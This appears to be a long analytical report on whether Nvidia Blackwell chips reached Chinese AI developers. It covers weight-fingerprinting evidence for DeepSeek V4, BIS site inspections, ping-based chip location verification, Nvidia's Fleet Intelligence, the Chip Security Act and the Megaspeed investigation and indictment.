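A model's design can hint at which chips its developers used. The V4 report describes doing some calculations with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips handle in hardware and Hopper chips do not. But developers can imitate 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, and they may design a model for the machines their customers will use later.

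### What DeepSeek said about V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. *DeepSeek-V4* is more cautious about the part of the software that divides the model's work among chips. It says the developers "validated" this scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and the speedups it lists are for running models. The developers published the Nvidia version of that code.

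According to Quartz (2026), Huawei acknowledged that its processors were used in the training, but no outsiders knew how the work was split between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. Huawei machines can do some of this work, since *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the finished V4 models on a large Huawei Ascend system. The Huawei announcement therefore doesn't contradict the official's claim about Blackwells, because DeepSeek could have used both.

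### Traces in the published weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best evidence about V4 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He used only the models' weights (parameters), which DeepSeek lets anyone download.

Before training starts, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers. A starting number called a seed determines all of them. The chip divides the job among many threads that run in parallel, and each thread fills positions at regular intervals. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that a large job uses 2,048 threads per processing unit. An H100 or H800 has 132 units in use, so it runs 270,336 threads. A B200 has 148 units and runs 303,104 threads, and a GB200, a version that Nvidia sells in large racks,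 has 152 units and runs 311,296.

The same seed therefore puts the numbers in different places on different chips. Training later changes most weights but leaves some nearly unchanged, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout to find the one that best matched these nearly unchanged weights, then tested it on weights he had kept out of the search.

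V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, matched a B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched a GB200 or GB300. V3 matched Hopper, which DeepSeek had said it used. Some matches will occur by luck when so many combinations are tested. DePue expected the best lucky match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result is from random variation. For each of the six models he matched to Blackwell chips, including the two from DeepSeek, the strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware.

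DePue found only one alternative, an AMD chip with some of its units switched off, which can produce the same layouts. Nvidia and AMD chips round one calculation slightly differently. According to Owen, V4-Flash matched Nvidia on 363 of the 377 values where the two disagree, and AMD on none. That test didn't work for V4-Pro, but a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in a strange way to get the same layouts from AMD chips. Exporting the AMD chip to China also requires a licence.

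Unlike the news stories, this is independent confirmation. The official had no influence over the numbers in files that DeepSeek published two months later, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the search. The result also means that DeepSeek did not remove every trace, contrary to the official's prediction.

DePue found Blackwell traces in the newest models of four Chinese developers. Those of five others matched Hopper, and the tenth developer's had no Nvidia pattern. An accusation of using Blackwells against one of these ten, picked at random, would have had a 40% chance of being right. The official's February claim was better than a guess, but one correct claim of this kind doesn't show that officials are reliable in general. Kratsios was apparently also right about the type of chip, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched a GB200 or GB300.

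DePue's method identifies the chip that created a model's starting weights. That chip is usually, but not always, in the cluster that trains the model. One Moonshot model had weights from a Hopper chip and a small part that matched Blackwell. DeepSeek could have started V4 on Blackwells and done some of the training on Huawei chips.

The method also can't settle the June 2025 dispute between Nvidia and the State Department official. The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same pattern, so V3's weights fit both accounts equally well.

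### Which points have evidence

Of the five things needed to prove smuggling, only the user's identity is well established for V4. DeepSeek created the starting weights for both V4 models, almost certainly on Blackwells, and probably trained the models at least partly on the same machines.

Nobody has publicly shown that these chips reached China. The evidence that they were in Inner Mongolia is one official's word, with some support from The Information's sources if they were independent. The two V4 models began on different types of machine, which may have been in different places. DeepSeek could have rented some or all of these machines in Southeast Asia, as other Chinese developers have done.

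There is no public evidence of which buyer the chips came from. The Information described a diversion method, but nobody has published a serial number, an invoice or the name of a company that ordered the servers.

Whether anyone broke a rule depends mostly on where the chips were. If the Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly exported them illegally. If DeepSeek rented them abroad before November 2026, that was probably lawful. It is less clear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could lawfully buy them. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that officials worried about a gap in the rules for such purchases. The officials were apparently not sure that Chinese companies had obtained all their Blackwells illegally.

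DePue estimates that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro (full range 750 to 6,000) and 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash (full range 250 to 4,500). These estimates rest on the formula above and on assumptions about time and efficiency. The same arithmetic gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. That match gives the method some support, but it is only one check.

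The central estimate for V4-Pro is roughly 5,000 to 6,000 H100 equivalents. Even if DeepSeek had smuggled every chip, that would be about 2 per cent of the low end of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling through 2025. An official could therefore be completely right about DeepSeek and still tell the public little about how many chips are smuggled overall.

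## Site inspections and chip location checks

DePue could tell what kind of chip DeepSeek had used, but not which country it was in. One way to find out is to send someone to look. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, completes about 1,800 such visits a year, for all kinds of exported goods. Engineers have also worked out how to estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a message sent over the internet.

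### How officials check on a buyer

An end-use check is a visit by officials, either before a shipment to judge whether the buyer is reliable, or afterwards to see whether the goods are where the documents say. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 54 checks before shipment and 1,786 after it in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

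Inspections before shipment are tied to a licence application, and until November 2026 sellers of AI chips did not need a licence for most buyers in Southeast Asia. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that they now need one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS can therefore ask to see a data centre in these countries before the servers leave the factory.

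The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, not chips bound for China, but BIS generally uses the same procedure.

A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. After a supervisor approves a target, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the invoice and air waybill, and tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. An export control officer, usually posted to a US embassy or consulate, then arranges a date, visits the site, tries to account for the goods and writes a trip report.

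The officer also recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the goods as the rules require, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found.

Advance notice of an inspection is hard to avoid because American officers have no authority to enter a Malaysian data centre without permission. This notice gives a dishonest buyer time to stage the site, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with dummy servers.

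The auditors found that the eight specialists chose their targets differently. Most did not report using BIS's own targeting guidelines, and one had not heard of them. One specialist looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. A visit five years after delivery would be nearly useless for AI servers, because an honest buyer might well have sold or scrapped them by then.

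Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 544 were rated favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 "unverified". BIS argued that the checks worked because almost 20 per cent were not rated favourable, but in most of those cases the officer couldn't complete the check. Officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6 per cent of the checks. Neither percentage measures how common diversion is, because the specialists had picked these shipments for looking suspicious.

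The records supporting a rating can also be incomplete. The auditors found that 111 of the 157 checks they examined had no shipping records or evidence from the site in BIS's main system. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had sometimes approved ratings without seeing the photographs. A statement that BIS visited a company and rated it favourably therefore gives an outsider much weaker evidence than the photographs and serial numbers from the visit would.

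BIS did not always act on bad results either. One company listed a Hong Kong address as the final destination of its goods, but it ignored the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, which warns exporters about buyers the government could not confirm as genuine. Nobody nominated the company, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

### Eleven officers

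Officers posted abroad made roughly 1,620 of the visits in fiscal 2025, or about 88 per cent. They made just over 1,400 the year before, according to a bill on congress.wiki. BIS doesn't say in its summary of its enforcement work how many visits in either year concerned AI chips.

During the period the auditors studied, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst at ten posts around the world, so at least eight posts had only one person. BIS did not list the posts in its reply to the auditors, so the number in Asia is unclear. Two agents based in the United States also travelled to countries outside the officers' areas.

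If there were still 11 officers in fiscal 2025, each made about 147 visits on average, or nearly three a week, on top of travelling and writing reports. That would leave little time to examine a data centre with thousands of servers. The load may have been lighter, because Congress has since funded more officers.

BIS had a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request would add 40 officers abroad to the existing 11. Mondaq describes it as a request for 1,077 additional employees, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 as the total number of positions sought. It is probably the total, because the congressional auditor GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, and the increases listed in both law-firm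 summaries add 425, which makes 1,010, close to 1,077.

The Inspector General's office criticised BIS for checking less than 1 per cent of all items exported each year. BIS replied, reasonably, that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless. The share of high-risk shipments that officers check would be a more useful figure. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many of those shipments it ought to check, but BIS refused, saying that an "arbitrary number" would push staff to rush. Without such a figure, the number of checks can't show what share of diverted chips BIS is likely to find.

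### Boxes, serial numbers and working machines

The evidence from a site visit depends on what the visitor does. Counting boxes is quick, and a big shortfall is a good reason to investigate. Finding the expected number of boxes proves less, because a box can be empty or contain a replica.

Matching a machine's serial number against the seller's records ties the machine to a particular sale. But the serial number label is a sticker, and smugglers have reportedly copied serial numbers onto other machines. Reading the number electronically from a running server gets around swapped labels, though the inspector then has to trust the software that displays it.

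Staging is least likely to succeed when the visitor tests working machines. The visitor chooses some servers, has the operator switch them on, and checks that each chip can identify itself cryptographically and complete a calculation, which an empty case cannot do. The test requires technical skill, electricity and a network connection at the site. The Inspector General's office describes officers collecting photographs, emails and shipping documents, but does not mention them switching anything on.

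An inspector can detect large-scale diversion by testing a random sample of servers. If a fifth of the servers in a large data centre are fakes, the chance that 20 picked at random are all genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Small thefts are harder to detect. If only one server in a hundred is a fake, a sample of 20 misses all the fakes 82 per cent of the time. The method also fails if the host chooses which machines to test.

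Even a perfect test shows only where the servers were on the day of the test. The operator could ship them elsewhere a week later, or could have borrowed them for the visit.

Sellers carry out checks too. Nvidia has done so at Megaspeed and elsewhere, and said in November 2026 that it would continue verifying shipments at customers' sites. A seller knows its own hardware better than an embassy officer, but it also wants to keep the customer. An employee may also lie for private reasons, as the Nvidia manager in the Keelung case allegedly did about a site verification.

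### Trackers in the packaging

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that American authorities had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers they thought likely to end up in China. Dell and Super Micro had made some of the servers.

A tracker signal from Shenzhen is excellent evidence that something left its declared route and reached China, and the buyer had no chance to prepare for the check. But the tracker shows only the location of whatever it is attached to. If smugglers repack the servers, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case, a tracker hidden in the old packaging stays behind. Batteries also run down, and smugglers who know about trackers can search for them.

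The authorities used trackers on shipments they already suspected. If half of those shipments went to China, that would indicate how accurate the suspicions were, but not what share of all servers is diverted.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place where it is supposed to be. Most of the American debate concerns a version in which the chip answers a timed message, or "ping". A typical design gives each chip a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware that the chip uses to sign messages.

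1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied (if nobody has copied its key) and that it did not prepare the answer beforehand.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

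The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds over fibre, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds on each leg, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because routers, bends in the cable route and the chip's calculations use some of the time. Microwave and satellite links can be faster than fibre, at up to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow 1,500 km.

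If the server is in Singapore, a valid reply within 10 milliseconds rules out all of mainland China and Hong Kong, even on the cautious figure, because the nearest part of China's Hainan province is almost 2,000 km away. It does not show that the chip is in the right building, or even the right country. Jakarta is only about 900 km from Singapore, so a chip that should be in Malaysia could be in Indonesia and still pass.

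Faster replies make the circle smaller, and an inspector can use several servers in different places to find the area where their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

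A slow reply is much harder to interpret. If a reply to a test from Singapore takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, which is far enough to be in Hong Kong or Shanghai. It could also be in Malaysia on a congested network. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps, since congestion varies over time.

When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, a smuggler may have disconnected it from the internet, but it may also belong to an honest owner and be broken, switched off or on an isolated network. A missing response is still a good reason to send an inspector, and location checks may be most useful for choosing which sites to inspect. A few officers could skip the sites where every chip responds and visit those where thousands have stopped responding.

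The method has two further weaknesses, even when a chip's reply is fast and valid. Voltgrid News relays a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip. The 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta that INF Tech could use from Shanghai would pass every location test, because they were where their operator said they were.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

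Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia had built a tool for checking chip location but had only demonstrated it privately. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that estimates a chip's location without GPS and uses security features already in the chip. Nvidia confirmed to Tom's Hardware that it was working on a "customer-installed software agent" to monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", but did not formally confirm that the software could locate a chip (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*).

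The tool is now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the software on their own servers, and Nvidia runs the service that collects the reports. The tool is free, and its code is open source. Besides location, it reports power use, how busy the chips are, hot spots, software settings and errors, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Many operators would want most of this other data even without location checks.

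Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products during BIS audits.

The 100,000 chips are only slightly more than the roughly 80,000 that Epoch AI counts in the Super Micro case alone. They are also a poor sample for measuring diversion because their owners volunteered, and a company planning to send servers to China is very unlikely to have installed the software. Requiring the software would remove this bias for the companies covered, but Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for operators that refuse.

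Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If so, the tool can't provide signed reports for the older H100s and H200s involved in many of the known smuggling cases.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed the technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". An operator that controls the technology's reports could show them to BIS only when they look good, and Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive anything outside an audit.

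### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

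In July the proposal seemed likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office, cited several sources who expected the defence bill's managers to include it. The proposal was still under consideration in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and it had not become law by the end of the month.

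The bill allows alternatives to tracking chips, though people often describe it as a tracking mandate. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 version, would have accepted periodic inspections at the buyer's site, certifications by an American company that kept secure control of the chips, or pings. Newsroom America described much the same choice in November 2026. If the final law keeps these options, a seller could comply without any chip responding to a ping, and the evidence would be no better than today's inspections and company statements.

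The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account alone might be weak evidence. But Nvidia has since announced that it will require its own location tool abroad, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for newer chips.

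Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. That answers the objection about what the government could demand, but extra software with access to every server could still have a flaw that an attacker can use.

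Privacy depends a good deal on the design. A ping needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, and a cloud company may not want its supplier to know how busy its machines are. Customers can read its open-source code to see what data it sends. Some resellers seem willing to accept monitoring if it helps them get licences. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that "by all means, we're going to do it".

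China's government raised concerns about location tracking in Nvidia's chips before Nvidia announced a tool for checking their location. Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting in the summer of 2025 about "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

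Opponents of the bill can argue that a legal requirement would make this accusation partly true and push Chinese customers, and perhaps others, towards Huawei. But Beijing restricted H20 imports when no American law required tracking, so the absence of such a law did not keep that market open. The argument is stronger in countries such as Malaysia, where buyers can choose freely between American and Chinese chips and might dislike having to report to Washington. Nobody has yet measured how many would switch.

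## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. Journalists, Nvidia's inspectors, the Singapore police and American prosecutors have all investigated whether it kept the chips there or sent some on to China. Their findings came out between October 2025 and December 2026 and often seem to contradict each other, mainly because the investigators counted different things. Prosecutors now allege that servers went to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has tested the allegation.

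### A new customer with $2 billion to spend

According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Its head, Alice Huang, committed in 2024 to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the following year. Megaspeed put its servers in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented out computing time to customers such as Alibaba. Thairath notes that US rules allowed such rentals at the time.

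In October 2025, the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from ImportGenius, a trade data company, to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion worth of advanced Nvidia products. Most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions, a description that fits Aivres, the Inspur affiliate. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees there. That is a warning sign for a company spending so much, but a weak one, because a cloud company's machines and technicians are usually elsewhere.

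The newspaper had established who bought the chips and who sold them, but had not shown that any went to China. Tom's Hardware nevertheless headlined its summary with a company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion worth of processors.

### How Bloomberg counted 136,000 chips

Bloomberg published a larger total that December, of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion that Megaspeed imported from its launch in 2023 through November 2025. More than half were Blackwells. The total came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by another data company, Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025).

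The two totals imply an average of about $33,800 per chip, which is believable for a mix of H100s at around $25,000 and more expensive Blackwells. Confusing chips with eight-chip servers would have made the average far too high or far too low.

The customs records don't show whether a shipment stayed in the country, and they could count some servers twice. Bloomberg's total combines two countries, so a server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear twice, as could one that went abroad for repair and came back. Double counting is probably small compared with 136,000 chips, but nobody has published the individual entries, so this can't be checked.

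In September, C4ADS (2026) repeated the $4.6 billion figure but attributed it to press reports, so the study does not independently confirm it. It also said the imports began in 2022, a year before Megaspeed existed. The study's own contribution was to find a "web" of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

### What Nvidia counted

Nvidia had to work out separately how many chips Megaspeed should have. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that Nvidia sells mostly through partners. Nvidia therefore depended on those partners for buyers' names. It then sent staff to look for the chips.

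Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to Cryptopolitan's description of inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials. Customs records put the number imported at more than 68,000. About 17,500 of those arrived in November 2025, perhaps after the visits. Even excluding that shipment total, roughly 45,000 or more Blackwells were missing from the sites that Nvidia had seen, and most had arrived over six months earlier.

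In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference.

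With a total this large, "substantially" could still leave many chips unaccounted for. If Nvidia had found 98 per cent of 136,000 chips, about 2,700 would still be missing, more than DePue's central estimate of the number DeepSeek used on V4-Pro.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a further discrepancy, which Bloomberg reported in November 2026. Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low. If Bloomberg measured this shortfall against the 136,000 imports, Nvidia's count was about 86,000. That figure is a count of sales, not of chips found on site, so Nvidia could have compiled it without visiting any data centre.

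The two discrepancies are therefore different measurements, though both are around 50,000. The first compares imports with the Blackwells that visitors saw, and the second compares sales known to Nvidia with a larger total. They may involve many of the same chips, but no published record shows how many. Epoch AI describes only the first when it writes that Megaspeed seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

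The low sales count also weakens Nvidia's assurances from 2025, because an inspector can look only for chips on the list. If Nvidia used the same list for its visits, it could have found nearly all the chips on it without knowing about 50,000 others.

### Innocent and guilty explanations

Missing chips are not necessarily smuggled chips. The table gives the main explanations and the evidence that would test each one.

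| Explanation | Export violation? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers were in storage, waiting for space or electricity | No | A warehouse count by serial number |
| Servers were at data centres that Nvidia did not visit | Not by itself | Leases, and visits to every landlord |
| Customs records counted some servers twice | No | Serial numbers matched across import entries |
| Megaspeed resold servers to lawful buyers elsewhere | Usually not | Invoices and export declarations |
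| Another firm bought servers for Megaspeed, so Nvidia's list left them out | Depends on where they went and who owned them | Server makers' invoices matched to import entries |
| Megaspeed or its partners sent servers to China | Yes, without a licence | Freight records, or the same chips found in China |

In 2025, it was reasonable to guess that the servers were in storage. According to Cryptopolitan, Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A company that rushed to buy that many servers might well have had nowhere to put them, but a smuggler would also have had reason to buy before the deadline.

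Keeping chips in storage is also expensive because they lose value while unused. At $35,000 each, 45,000 chips would cost nearly $1.6 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, six months in storage wastes about $160 million. A company might accept that loss for a short time if it could not otherwise get the chips, but this explanation becomes less plausible the longer they stay in storage.

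Finding every chip would not settle the legal question either, because US investigators were also asking whether Megaspeed was in practice a Chinese company. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. A share register could support that claim without showing who controlled the company or whose money paid for the servers.

Some of the evidence on this point is suggestive but thin. According to a 2024 investor presentation in Mandarin, the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was "in a specific area". Investigators also found a Chinese company that used the same branding and advertised jobs in Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips. The cluster could have been in Shanghai, but it could also have been in Malaysia, since engineers in Shanghai can maintain servers abroad over the internet, or the claim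 could have been exaggerated.

### Two landlords and a late shipment

Bloomberg's reporting in November 2026 also cast doubt on Nvidia's site visits. Nvidia had told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment.

This is a serious discrepancy, but how to interpret it depends on when Bloomberg asked the operators. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so an operator could truthfully deny having its hardware in 2026 after hosting it in 2025. An operator may also know the racks only by another tenant's name. If the operators meant that they had never hosted Megaspeed, Nvidia's list of visits was wrong, and the inventory based on it was perhaps wrong too. Dated leases and visitor logs would show whether they had hosted it.

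Nvidia says that it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the ban still applies. Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. Stanciuc adds that the Commerce Department has since let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Those items could hardly account for a shipment of this size.

The ban and the imports can both be real, because a ban on Nvidia's own sales does not recall chips it has already sold to a server maker. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that internal Megaspeed records, leaked later and seen by Reuters, include an $804 million GB300 order from a supplier linked to Inspur. That is within about 2 per cent of the value of the November imports, so it may be the same order. If it is, Megaspeed was able to get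 Nvidia's newest chips through a middleman five months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

Nvidia gave little public hint of the ban. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. This may have been true, since Nvidia could have stopped selling to Megaspeed without a government order. But most readers would have concluded that Megaspeed was still a customer in good standing. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner a year later.

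### Police findings and leaked contracts

The Singapore police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025. They suspected false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive, whom the press identified as Alice Huang, had committed an offence. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs made this public on 12 November.

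That conclusion concerned one person's offences in Singapore, where breaking an American licence rule is not necessarily a crime, so it did not clear Megaspeed of smuggling. The police also assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had said nearly the opposite in about August 2026, when he told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out, according to a person familiar with the call. She may have exaggerated her role to Nvidia and minimised it to the police. Neither account can be taken at face value, and her real role matters because it helps to show who controlled the company.

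On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce had begun looking into the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, a month before Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales. The departments said they were correcting inaccurate reports, but Evertiq points out that they did not say which ones.

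Megaspeed had said in a statement on 12 November that it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously", had cooperated with the US authorities, and had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could be very useful if the lawyers record serial numbers from working machines and someone else compares them with the server makers' sales records, but it would be much less useful if the company, which is under investigation, provided only a total.

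Reuters then reported on 1 December that internal records showed $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the export controls on China. AsiaOne's headline, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), gives the same amount in Singapore dollars, which a hurried reader could mistake for a larger sum in US dollars.

The contracts are worth almost three times as much as the known imports, but this does not mean that two-thirds of the hardware is missing, because a contract may cover servers that never arrived. The total may also count some servers twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again in its deal with the customer who would use them. The records list $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit, which might have been for computing time outside China or for the servers themselves. According to Kagi News' *Megaspeed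 records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), the reports do not show that the hardware reached China.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed was unwilling to let it inspect part of the hardware there. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

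The refusal is important evidence because a witness reported it under oath, even though doing so did not help his company. It is also ambiguous, because a cloud company may have promised its customers that no outsider would touch their machines, and refusing to open a machine does not show that its chips are missing. Still, Nvidia evidently took the refusal seriously enough to give up a customer that had spent billions.

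It is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia said in November 2025. If Megaspeed had kept inspectors away from some of the chips, Nvidia needed a later and fuller inspection before it could say the chips were where they were supposed to be. It may have done one, since it visited more warehouses, but it has not published the results.

Nvidia has also given two reasons for the ban. Teter told the White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. But the New York Times investigation came out in October 2025, four months after the ban. There may have been earlier publicity, or the person who described Teter's call may have misremembered it. The refused inspection fits the dates better. Another Fortune story, linked in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), also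 connects the ban to boxes that Megaspeed would not open.

Jensen Huang's written statement to the committee does not mention the refusal. He wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". A count of chips cannot refute this, because it is a claim about his beliefs. Senators were right to ask for Nvidia's records as well as his recollections.

### The indictment of 8 December 2026

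Five days later, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese electronics executive, to the case against Liaw and Chang. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao faces three conspiracy counts, for export violations, smuggling and defrauding the government. He and Chang are fugitives.

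Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. U.S. Attorney Jamie McDonald said some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military. AFP adds that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. That makes Shao a worrying middleman, but it does not establish that this company used the chips.

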